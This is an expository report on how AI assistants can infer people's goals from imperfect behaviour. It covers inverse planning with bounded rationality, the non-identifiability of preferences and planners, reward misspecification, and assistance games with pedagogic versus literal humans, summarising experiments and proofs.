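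In a third experiment, 50 people saw someone choose doughnuts twice and take the long route to the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café, and 54% of the participants thought so too. The margin of error was 7 points, so people in general may be evenly split. But if the participants had only counted choices, nearly all would have picked doughnuts. A model that leaves out temptation picks doughnuts and treats the trip to the café as noise.

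### A bad plan or a series of bad steps

Beth's route was a good plan for someone with her weakness. People also follow bad plans, and the Boltzmann model handles these poorly because it treats each wrong step as a separate mistake. Suppose someone walks ten steps into a dead end. If each step has an independent one in ten chance of being wrong, the chance of taking all ten is one in ten billion. If instead one in ten of the person's plans is short-sighted, and they follow each plan carefully, a single error can explain all ten steps.

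Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built this idea into an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search. Its imagined planner searches for a route until it has used up a limited, randomly chosen budget of thought. It then carries out the best partial plan it has found and plans again from there. The randomness is in the search for a plan, not in the steps that follow. The observer's side works as follows:

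1. Start with many guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it.
2. After each observed move, give more weight to the guesses that predicted it.
3. Drop guesses with very low weight, but sometimes bring back a goal if the person now seems close to it.
4. Extend a plan only when the person has reached the end of it or done something it didn't predict.

*Building machines that better understand human goals*, an account from MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, compares this to watching a friend cook. Once the friend has made dough, an observer can rule out dishes that aren't baked. The friend may also not plan far enough ahead and, for example, not realise that they need two free hands to open the refrigerator.

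The main test was a puzzle in which a figure collects one of three coloured gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. In one case, the figure set off, realised it needed another key and went back for it. Eight people changed their guesses about its goal when it turned back, and so did the algorithm. A Boltzmann observer kept favouring the wrong gem because it treats undoing earlier steps as ordinary noise. Across ten paths, the correlation with people's guesses was 0.89 for the algorithm and 0.51 for the Boltzmann observer.

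Eight people is a small sample, but the comparison was demanding because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had let this Boltzmann observer see the paths in advance so that it could compute its answers. It then named the right goal about as often as the new algorithm. Without seeing the paths first, it spent nearly an hour preparing for the gem puzzle and still produced nothing useful, while the new algorithm needed about three seconds. The new algorithm's advantages are therefore its speed and its resemblance to human judgement. It also worked on paths that five real people produced. After seeing three-quarters of a path, it picked the right gem 79% of the time, and the right word in a block-stacking task 73% of the time.

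Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a machine should not take someone's failure to reach a goal as evidence that they never wanted it. A user's unfinished or broken work can still show an assistant what the user was trying to do.

### Confused goals, short-sighted plans and slips

Alanqary and colleagues extended this algorithm to cover mistakes of goal and execution as well as mistakes of plan.

How long a mistake lasts helps to identify what kind of mistake it is. In an example from Alanqary and colleagues, someone who turns back for their keys after one step out of the house may just have moved too soon, while someone who turns back at the bus stop more likely forgot to plan for the keys.

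Their first experiment used the gem puzzle, with 16 paths. Some were efficient, and the others contained slips, plans that required turning back, or plans that failed permanently. In one of these failures, the figure used its only key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem, which left it stuck at the second. The 18 people in the analysis recognised red as the goal as soon as the first door opened, although they could see that the figure would never reach it. At that moment, the Boltzmann observer lowered the probability of red and favoured the yellow gem because it was the only one the figure could still reach.

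The full model's guesses correlated with people's at 0.87, higher than those of the Boltzmann observer or of versions that left out one kind of mistake. The Boltzmann observer matched people best with a beta of 0.125, the lowest value that Alanqary and colleagues tried. At that value, again counting only distance, a step towards the goal is 1.3 times as likely as a step directly away from it. The Boltzmann observer had to treat the figure as moving almost at random to accommodate the failed plans.

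The second experiment used the block-stacking task with the misspelling "paer", and the full model's guesses had a correlation of 0.86 with those of 27 people. The full model did best when the figure had confused its goal, but simpler models did slightly better on bad plans and slips. Even the Boltzmann observer did well on the bad plans, probably because the figure had to undo only one or two moves, which are easy to explain as noise. In the gem puzzle, too, models that allowed only slips did slightly better on slips. The full model is therefore most useful when a mistake lasts for several steps or makes the goal unreachable.

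Alanqary and colleagues also asked people whether they had noticed a mistake in the last two clips. Nobody reported a mistake when there was none. When there was one, 81% noticed it in the gem puzzle and 70% in the word task, but people correctly identified slips of execution only 20% of the time. People can evidently tell what someone wants even when they can't identify what went wrong.

### What the observer can think of

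People who watch others also have limited time to think. To infer that the dot in the maze wasn't heading for B, they had to notice the shorter route through the gap, and in a more complicated setting they may miss a shorter route. Nakahashi and Yamada showed 47 people part of the path a figure took while collecting pieces to build an object, in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (2018). There were several copies of each piece, so the figure could build the same object in many ways.

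Full inverse planning includes all of these ways, and its estimates correlated with people's average ratings at 0.765. A model that gave more weight to easily predicted plans reached 0.916. Nakahashi and Yamada designed the tasks to make the two models disagree, so the gap is larger than it would be in ordinary cases. Full inverse planning did worst when the figure still had several pieces to collect, and therefore many possible plans.

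An assistant that plans better than its user may have the opposite problem. It will notice shortcuts that the user never considered, and it may wrongly conclude that the user had a reason to avoid them.

Considering every possible mental state doesn't necessarily make predictions more accurate. Pöppel and Kopp had people find their way through mazes in which some participants couldn't see which exit was theirs and others couldn't see the whole maze. Pöppel and Kopp got better predictions by using a simple model for each kind of ignorance, and switching models when the current one stopped fitting, than by tracking every combination of goals and beliefs at once.

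*Factive mindreading* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from simulations. Observers that never represent other agents' beliefs make mistakes in the same cases as young children and non-human primates, and even the more sophisticated observers represent beliefs only when they have to. Observers like these will sometimes miss the false belief behind a puzzling choice.

### What the person overlooked

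Recent work has added other limits on the person being watched. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who thinks about only some of the objects on the road. The driver weighs how much an object matters to the plan against the effort of considering it, but is also influenced by habit. For example, someone who learned to drive in southern California may tend to ignore ice that someone from North Dakota would look out for.

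On the simulated road, ice makes a car slip sideways 40% of the time, and hitting a parked car loses the driver 100 points. A driver with a moderate tendency to ignore ice crosses one patch and avoids another, while a driver with a strong tendency crosses both and risks hitting the parked cars. An observer who assumes that drivers notice everything might conclude that these drivers don't mind a crash, when they only overlooked the ice.

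Banerjee and colleagues tried to recover such habits from the paths of 1,000 simulated drivers. They could estimate a tendency to ignore traffic cones more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars. The penalty was 10 points for hitting a cone and 100 for hitting a parked car, so drivers usually paid attention to parked cars whatever their habits, and a tendency to ignore them rarely showed. Some of the most dangerous blind spots may therefore be among the hardest to detect from ordinary behaviour. The method also worked in scenarios from real traffic recordings, but the drivers there were simulated too, so it still needs testing on people.

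Other researchers have tried to do without a hand-made list of goals. The observer in the gem puzzle had three to choose from, but an assistant's users could want almost anything. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) has a robot infer a person's intention as a short computer program, which can specify steps, their order and physical constraints. *AutoToM* (2025) automates building the model itself, by proposing which goals, beliefs and observations matter to a question and then adjusting the proposal. It still assumes that the person acts rationally given those goals and beliefs. Better tools for generating explanations don't guarantee a single answer, because different combinations of aims and errors can produce the same behaviour.

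None of these models includes an audience. Their planners choose a route based on where it leads and how much effort it takes, so the probability of a path is the same whether or not anyone is watching. Suppose Beth is walking with a friend who keeps suggesting doughnuts, and she takes the long road partly so that the friend will drop the subject. Inverse planning could correctly infer that she would rather eat at the café, but it can't represent her wish for the friend to notice. If she walked farther than she needed to so that the friend would get the point, as people sometimes do when they want others to understand their intentions, the models would attribute the extra distance to carelessness or a second errand.

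## One behaviour, many pairs of aims and errors

The models in the last section can be used to infer a walker's goal because each includes an assumption about how the walker plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that without such an assumption, no amount of observed behaviour is enough to learn both what people want and how they go wrong.

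They describe a person with two functions. The reward function R gives a number to every action in every situation, and stands for what the person wants. The planner p turns any reward function into a policy, which is a complete account of what the person would do in each situation. All the person's skill, biases and blind spots belong to the planner. A pair fits the observed policy π if

```
p(R) = π
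```

Any reward function R can belong to such a pair, because R can be combined with a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. More observation doesn't help, because this is true even if the observer knows π perfectly.

Three pairs fit every policy. Here they explain a chess player who leaves the queen where the opponent can take it:

| Planner | Reward function | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
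| Perfect: picks the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The player wanted to make exactly this move |
| Perverse: picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The player wanted to make any move but this one |
| Indifferent: produces the same actions for any reward | 0 for everything | The player has no preferences and would have made this move anyway |

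These explanations are absurd, but they predict every move correctly. An assistant that has no way to rule them out can't help safely, because whatever it does, the user's behaviour fits some reward function under which the assistant's loss is at least half the worst possible.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When many explanations fit the evidence, the usual advice is to prefer the simplest. In their argument, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

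1. Take the simplest pair that fits. A short extra instruction applies its planner to its reward function, which gives π. So a program for π is at most slightly longer than a program for the simplest pair.
2. A few more lines turn π into any of the three pairs in the table. The perfect planner only has to search for the highest reward, and its reward function only has to check whether an action matches π.
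3. All three pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest.
4. Now take the pair that describes the person correctly. Reverse the sign of every reward, and make the planner aim for the opposite of whatever its reward function favours. The two changes cancel out, so the new pair also fits π and is about as simple. But it has the person wanting the opposite of what they really want.

They also conjecture that the correct pair is more complex than the three in the table, because it has to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

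The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. If the brain works out actions from aims, the shortest program for π may contain the correct pair, which would then be as simple as any other. The correct pair might also be simpler than its mirror image, since reversing the signs takes a few extra bits. Under a rule that halves a pair's probability for each extra bit, ten bits would make the correct pair about 1,000 times as likely. However, program lengths depend on the programming language, and another reasonable language could remove such a small difference, so simplicity is a poor safeguard against getting someone's aims backwards.

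### A queen left to be taken

Most observers would consider more sensible explanations. The player may want to lose, perhaps to encourage a child. They may have overlooked the bishop that attacks the queen. Or they may be sacrificing the queen because taking it allows a winning reply. Overlooking the bishop is a mistake, while the other two are hidden reasons. Some further observations would help to separate them:

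| Further observation | Wants to lose | Blundered | Sacrificing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player does it again in a similar position | Likely | Likely, if they keep overlooking bishops | Likely, if the trick works again |
| Someone points out the bishop before the move is final | Leaves the queen | Moves the queen | Leaves the queen |
| The opponent takes the queen, which allows a winning reply | Avoids the reply | May or may not find it | Plays it |

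The observer learns little from seeing the move again. The warning identifies the blunder, and the player's response to the capture then distinguishes a sacrifice from a wish to lose.

But no observation of this kind would rule out a player who wants to win and always chooses the worst move for winning. That player makes the same moves as a skilled player who wants to lose, including after a warning. Observers dismiss the possibility that the player wants to win because they assume people don't think that way, but they can't infer that from the moves.

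Armstrong and Mindermann give a similar example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and call because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and take his confident play as a sign that he has the one hand that beats hers. An observer could tell which by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but only if the observer already makes the usual assumptions about people. Knowing how she reached her decision could also help, if the observer could tell which parts of her thinking were about the cards and which were about Bob.

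### Which assumptions to add

People often agree about each other's aims and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The Bayesian formula from the start of the report also requires such assumptions, because the observer can't calculate the probability of a choice given a mistake without first deciding how common each kind of planner is. Boltzmann rationality is one such assumption, and the practical question is whether a weaker one would be enough.

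An observer could assume that people usually tell the truth about their aims. This rules out a perverse planner that could otherwise account for their statements, since statements are behaviour too. People are less reliable judges of their own rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their values change with the order of the questions, that some people change their view of what is rational after hearing an argument against it, and that people often miss their own biases. A player's statement that they were trying to win is therefore better evidence than their claim that the move was sensible.

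Asking can also change what people pay attention to. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot learns from people's demonstrations and then requests more that target particular features of the task. The method assumes the same reward function for both sets of demonstrations but estimates people's rationality separately for each, since people attend to different things in them.

Another approach is to learn someone's biases from tasks where the goal is known. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this with 12 kinds of simulated people moving around mazes. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to temptation, some misjudged risks, and half also made random errors. A neural network learned how each kind planned, and inferred what they wanted in new mazes. The researchers then measured how much of the possible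 reward an optimal planner would collect if it pursued the inferred aims:

| What the observer assumed or knew | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| The person's goals in 7,000 other mazes | 89.5% |
| The person is close to optimal | 86.4% |
| The person is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| The person is optimal | 67.0% |
| Only that the person plans the same way each time | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the theorem. This observer learned almost nothing about what the simulated person wanted, but it was the best at predicting behaviour. When the person was optimal, it correctly predicted 72% of their moves in rearranged mazes, compared with 62% and 64% for the observers in the first two rows.

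Learning the planner also had a drawback, because the neural network planned imprecisely. When the person was optimal, an exact model of an optimal person achieved 98.1%, while the network that knew some of the goals achieved 86.9%. But when an otherwise optimal person made random errors, the exact model achieved only 8.7%, and the network achieved 91.4%. Shah and colleagues used only simulated people, and they acknowledge that real people may have different biases in different tasks. A developer's attempts to fix a failing test may therefore show an AI assistant how the developer makes mistakes in debugging, but not how they choose versions.

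An observer who knows someone's bias can learn more from that person's mistake than from a good choice. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a situation in which a rational person would move away from a hole whichever reward they preferred. An optimist takes the risk and goes for the larger reward, so the observer learns which reward they value more.

Sometimes the error is in the observer's records. A doctor's decision may look wrong because the doctor saw something that nobody wrote down. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) looks for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make an expert's actions appear optimal. If one plausible missing fact is enough, it is easier to believe that the expert had a reason the records don't show.

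### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but finishes late because they underestimated the work. An observer who instead attributes the lateness to a weakness for short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night. An assistant that drew this conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

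Smaller errors in the model can matter too. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked which wrong models would still lead an observer with unlimited data to the right aims. An observer who assumes that people are always optimal has no such guarantee if that assumption is wrong in any way. A Boltzmann observer can still work out the best course of action as long as the person takes the best actions most often. If only beta is wrong, this observer ranks all courses of action correctly.

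This is consistent with the earlier finding that overestimating beta is harmful, because the two cases involve different amounts of data. An observer who sees a commuter take the long road once needs to know beta to interpret that choice. After a thousand trips, the observer can tell which road the commuter prefers without knowing beta. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds that misjudging beta is a fairly mild error. Assuming the wrong amount of randomness is equivalent to scaling all the rewards up or down, and the limit on the resulting loss grows with the square of the error, so halving the error cuts the limit to a quarter.

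Errors about a person's patience can be much worse. Suppose someone can go straight home, which is worth 5, or stop at a café first. Consider two reward functions for the café route:

```
                    At the café    One step later    Value now if a reward one step later counts for

0.90            0.89
First function           0               0                   0               0
Second function        900           −1,000                  0              10
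```

The person goes straight home. An observer who assumes a discount of 0.90 can't tell the two functions apart, because both make the café route worth 0. If the true discount is 0.89, the second function makes the café route worth 10, so an assistant that had chosen that function would recommend the café to someone who prefers to go home.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that an observer can never use behaviour to tell apart reward functions that differ only by shifts like this, even if they know exactly how the person plans. As long as the discount is right, the shifts cancel out and are harmless.

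An observer can also be wrong about how a person's actions lead to results. Suppose that on a slippery floor, a step to the right is equally likely to land directly to the right, diagonally forward or diagonally back. One person gets 1 from each of these landings. Another gets −1 from landing directly to the right and 2 from either diagonal. For both people, the matching landings to the left have the opposite values. A step to the right is worth 1 on average to each of them, so they behave identically. On a dry floor, where people land where they aim, the first would go right and the second would go left.

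Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that this problem is general. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite ways. If the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or the effects of actions, the standard models can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true reward functions, which is about the distance between two unrelated ones.

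These are worst-case results, and one bad example is enough to remove a guarantee. Few people value a café visit at 900 and then lose 1,000 a moment later. Skalse and Abate agree that ruling out such reward functions might help, if the observer doesn't also rule out the true one. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also find that small, carefully chosen biases can cause arbitrarily large errors. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. Skalse and Abate object that this result requires a technical condition that may not hold in practice and a single best-fitting reward function, which rarely exists. An assistant with sensible expectations about people's aims is probably safer than the worst case suggests, but it should still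 check whether its conclusion holds under slightly different assumptions.

### Someone who is still finding out what they like

Most of these methods treat the planner as fixed, but people learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before finding that they like thrillers best. The viewer learns how much they enjoyed each film, while the recommendation system has only a record of what they chose.

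What the system can learn depends on how the viewer learns. Suppose first that the viewer is a no-regret learner, meaning their average loss from not always choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. The system can then do almost as well as the viewer by recommending whatever they chose last. Its total loss exceeds theirs by at most 1, where 1 is the largest possible difference in value between the best and worst options.

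However, the system may learn only the viewer's favourite genre. Someone who watches only thrillers from the start may like every genre equally or dislike all the others. Neither viewer has any regret and both make the same choices, so no method can be right about both. If the thrillers run out, the system has no basis for choosing what to suggest next.

Now suppose that the viewer's choices are Boltzmann-rational and that their estimates of what they enjoy become accurate over time. The system can then compare how often they choose each genre:

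```
value of A − value of B  =  log(frequency of A / frequency of B) / beta
```

If beta is 1 and the viewer eventually chooses thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and westerns 10%, thrillers are worth about 0.69 more than comedies, and comedies about 1.10 more than westerns. The paper proves that such estimates become accurate as the viewer learns, though the guarantee starts only once they have tried every option. The estimates are possible because the viewer's less-preferred choices show how they rank the alternatives.

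The method still relies on assumptions about the planner. The system has to know beta, and the viewer has to end up with accurate estimates of their own enjoyment. The paper acknowledges that real people may never form such estimates. Someone who gave up on westerns after one bad film would look the same as someone who gave them a fair chance and disliked them.

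## Choosing badly in order to teach

A viewer who knows that a recommendation system is learning from them may skip a film they would enjoy, because they don't want more recommendations like it. A system that assumes people watch what they like best will draw the wrong conclusion.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this kind of situation as what researchers now call an assistance game. A human and an assistant, usually a robot in this literature, act in the same environment and receive the same payoff. The payoff depends on the human's aims, which only she knows at the start, though both players know how likely each possible aim is. There is no separate reward for teaching or learning, so the human teaches and the assistant learns only because a better-informed assistant earns both of them a higher payoff.

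In the smallest example, a human and an assistant make paperclips and staples. The human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. She first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The assistant sees what she made, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples.

1. If she ignored the assistant, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her, since one of each is worth only 1.
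2. An assistant that expects this takes two staples to mean that θ is somewhere below 0.5. It makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her.
3. If she makes one of each, the assistant concludes that she values the two about equally. It makes 50 of each, worth 50.
4. By giving up 0.02 on her own turn, she gains 4.1 on the assistant's.

By the same calculation, making one of each is best whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. The best joint policy therefore includes moves that look wrong if you consider only the human's own turn. Averaged over all values of θ, the gain is small, from 69 to about 69.3, because she needs this signal only when she is nearly indifferent. In the Bonn experiment, the second player lost out by going along with a bid for the 9. Here the assistant gains whatever the human gains, so it has no reason to resist a signal it understands.

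### A worse demonstration

In another example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human steers a robot around a grid with two areas of high reward, and the robot later starts from a random square and acts alone. If the human only wants to score well, she goes straight to the better area and stays there, which teaches the robot little beyond where the highest reward is. If she wants to teach, she visits both areas, scoring less but giving the robot a much more accurate picture of the rewards.

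A simplified version shows when the detour is worth taking. Suppose each step that ends in area A gives a reward of 10, and each step that ends in area B gives a reward of 8. The areas are eight steps apart, and the human starts halfway between them with 20 steps to use.

| | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Human goes straight to A and stays | 170 |
| Human touches B, then goes to A and stays | 98 |
| Robot starts at B and knows only about A | 130 |
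| Robot starts at B and knows about both | 160 |

The detour costs 72 and earns 30 each time the robot starts at B, so it pays for itself by the third time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the two kinds of demonstration in simulation, using 500 random sets of rewards. Teaching did better on every measure of what the robot learned and how well it could then act, but the measures left out any reward given up during the demonstration. The robot did best when it expected a moderately careful human. A robot that expects random moves learns nothing from them. If it expects perfect moves, many different sets of rewards predict the same path, so the human can't show it which set is right.

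Finding the best joint policy takes a lot of computation. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) presented a much faster method in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the larger problems the method could solve, the human still taught and the robot still interpreted her moves as teaching.

### Showing and doing

People act differently when they are teaching. In the first experiment in *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), 59 people moved around a grid with three marked squares, one of which held a reward. One group earned a bonus for reaching the reward. The other group had to show a partner where it was, and their bonus depended on how well the partner then did. Even though reaching the square would reveal the reward's location, the people who were showing preferred routes that pointed to only one of the three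 squares. They took such a route on an average of 1.82 out of three trials, compared with 1.05 for the other group.

The second experiment, with 58 people, was about rules rather than places. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or cost two points, white tiles were always safe, and a yellow tile ended the round. People just doing the task took efficient routes, while those showing it wandered through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and went back and forth between safe tiles. Those showing the task averaged 1.38 returns to tiles they had already visited, compared with 0.10 for those just doing it.

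Both groups won about the same number of points. The extra steps looked pointless but took only time, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people will accept a real loss in order to teach, as the human with the paperclips does.

Ho and colleagues model the teacher as someone who works out what a learner would conclude from each path:

```
P(path | aim)  ∝  P(learner infers aim | path)^alpha
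```

This is close to the speaker in the rational speech act model, but with paths instead of words. It explains why someone teaching "even numbers" would give 2, 18 and 202 as examples rather than 2, 2 and 2.

The final test used a standard learning algorithm that assumes the demonstrator is only doing the task. It still recovered the rewards more accurately from people who were showing how to do the task than from people who were only doing it, so an assistant can benefit from teaching without recognising it as teaching.

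### An assistant that expects to be taught

An assistant that does recognise teaching can learn more from it. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a human wants to make soup but her robot believes she wants salad. Both recipes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread, but only the salad needs spinach. On her second turn, the human waits. A robot that assumes she ignores its beliefs when choosing her actions continues to believe she wants salad. A robot that expects her to correct its beliefs infers that she would have added spinach if she wanted salad, and it switches to soup. Her waiting is informative in the same way as the missing praise in the philosophy teacher's reference.

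With four recipes, the simulated pairs made the right dish this often:

| How careful the human is | Human ignores the robot's beliefs, and the robot assumes so | Each models the other |
|---|---|---|
| Beta of 1 | 24% | 29% |
| Beta of 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| Beta of 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

These humans behaved exactly as their robots expected, but real people may not. Even two willing partners need a shared convention. Fisac and colleagues imagine a human with a blue button and a red button. Pressing blue could mean "fetch the blue object", but it could equally well mean "fetch the red object" if both players expected that. Fisac and colleagues think people would settle on the obvious pairing as a focal point, but their model doesn't explain this choice.

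Partners can also learn a convention by playing repeatedly. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee. In the long run, the pair earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. But the human has to follow an algorithm too, which users won't do.

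### Which misreading does more harm

An assistant often can't tell whether someone is teaching it. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether it is safer to assume that the human is literal or pedagogic. A literal human acts only to get the task done, while a pedagogic human also acts to inform the assistant. A literal assistant assumes the human is literal, and a pragmatic assistant assumes she is pedagogic.

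In their example, an assistant watches someone take a walk and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is forbidden, both literal and pedagogic humans keep to the pavement. If it is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic human always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the assistant starts with even odds and sees the person keep to the pavement. A literal assistant lowers the probability that walking on the grass is allowed to one in three, while a pragmatic assistant lowers it to zero, because a pedagogic human would have crossed the grass if it were allowed.

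To put numbers on the four pairings, suppose both players receive 1 minus the square of the error in the assistant's probability. The average payoffs are:

| | Pedagogic human | Literal human |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic assistant | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Literal assistant | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings come in this order in every game where the players share a payoff U, though some may tie:

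```
U(pedagogic human, pragmatic assistant)  ≥  U(pedagogic human, literal assistant)

≥  U(literal human, literal assistant)

≥  U(literal human, pragmatic assistant)
```

The proof takes one step for each inequality.

1. The pragmatic assistant is the best reply to a pedagogic human, so no other assistant does better with her.
2. A pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal assistant as a literal human does. She needn't teach perfectly, as long as her teaching doesn't make things worse.
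3. The literal assistant is the best reply to a literal human.

So reading a teacher's choices literally is never worse than mistaking a non-teacher for a teacher. In the example, the literal assistant misses part of what the teacher meant, but when the user isn't teaching, the pragmatic assistant becomes certain of something nobody told it.

However, these two errors involve different humans, and an assistant can't choose which kind of human it has. The theorem shows that a literal assistant has a better worst case, but a pragmatic one can still do better on average. In the grass example, it does so if more than 60% of people are teaching, and with other payoffs the threshold could be well below half.

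### Teachers who don't follow the model

Milli and Dragan tested both assistants on the coloured-tile demonstrations from Ho and colleagues' experiment. Each assistant had to guess which of eight combinations of safe and dangerous colours was correct. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic assistant did worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal assistant did with people who were showing it. But the literal assistant also did slightly better than the pragmatic one with people who were showing the task, though the difference was not statistically significant. According to the theorem, the pragmatic assistant should have done better with them, and it did when Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated teachers.

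One reason is that people vary. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people doing the task, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those showing it. In a simulation where 70% of people taught and the rest didn't, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy dropped to 90%, while the literal assistant's hardly changed. The pragmatic assistant was still more accurate, so real teachers must also depart from the model in other ways. In their first experiment, Ho and colleagues had noticed that people showing the way to a corner square tended to swerve, which their model did not predict.

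Giving the pragmatic assistant a more accurate model of people didn't help. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can be better at predicting behaviour but worse for inferring aims. In their proof, the assistant assumes that two aims are equally likely when one is twice as common as the other. The less accurate model of behaviour happens to cancel this error, which the more accurate one leaves in place. Developers should therefore test whether an assistant infers people's aims correctly, as well as whether it predicts their behaviour.

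The grass example also suggests that an assistant should be most careful when inferring things from what a user did not do. Suppose a developer pins one package and leaves four others unpinned. A pragmatic assistant may reason that a developer who wanted the others left alone would have pinned them too, and upgrade all four. If the developer wasn't thinking about what the assistant would infer, the missing pins are only weak evidence. Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, consider people unlikely to communicate through actions that have real consequences. A user who can type an explanation has even less need to communicate that way.

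### When literal reading leaves no way to object

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) defend the pragmatic assistant on different grounds. They argue that it responds more to what people do, and so gives them more control, even if its model of them is inaccurate.

In their example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a stack of two. The person wants either an L or a second shape. The L needs one block on top and one at the side, in either order, while the second shape needs a block at the side next. If b is the robot's initial probability for the second shape, a literal robot that sees the person place a block at the side raises it to at most

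```
2b / (1 + b)
```

When b is below 1/3, this is below one half, so the robot finishes the L. It also finishes the L if the person places a block on top instead, so no move gets the person the second shape, however careful the robot thinks they are. But a pragmatic robot expects someone who wants the L to start at the top, where the meaning is clear, so it takes a block at the side as a request for the second shape.

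But the theorem still applies. Suppose b is 30%. The literal robot builds the wrong shape whenever the person wants the second one, which is 30% of the time. A fully pragmatic robot makes no errors with a pedagogic person, but with a literal person it builds the wrong shape whenever they want the L and happen to start at the side, which is 35% of the time.

These errors aren't equivalent, because a person can learn to avoid the pragmatic robot's errors by starting at the top, but nothing they learn will get the second shape out of the literal robot. The case for a literal assistant is therefore weaker when people use it often enough to learn how it interprets them, and when it gives them no other way to object.

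### Using words and actions together

An assistant has less need to guess whether an action was a signal if it can also use what the person says. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built one that assumes the person has a plan for both of them, follows their own part and mentions some of the rest:

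```
P(goal, plan | actions, words)
    ∝  P(goal, plan) × P(actions | plan) × P(words | plan)
```

A language model estimates the last term. The assistant excludes its own past actions from the evidence, because otherwise it might infer from having stood still so far that the person's goal required no help.

The main test used a version of the gem puzzle in which the assistant can fetch keys and open doors. In one case, the person asks for "the red key" when there are three, and their route shows which one they need. In another, they ask for one red key but need two to reach their gem. The assistant fetches both, without having to work out whether the person forgot the second key or thought it too obvious to mention.

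Across 30 puzzles, the assistant gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.55 using words alone and 0.31 using actions alone. A group of 100 people who judged the same puzzles averaged 0.67. The assistant chose the right keys to fetch or doors to open 97% of the time, compared with 58% to 65% for assistants that took the instruction literally. However, there were only four possible goals, and the assistant considered all of them.

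### Larger assistance games

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) moved to a game with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person builds a house in the video game Minecraft, and the assistant helps without seeing the design. Both gain a point for each correct block and lose one for each wrong block. The assistant learns to predict the design and the person's next actions, then searches ahead for useful moves.

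When helping a simulated person, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the person's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper built only 3% and saved about four actions. Real players rated the new assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed by how the new assistant handled corrections. When a player removed one or two misplaced blocks, it removed the others, treating a small action as evidence about the whole design.

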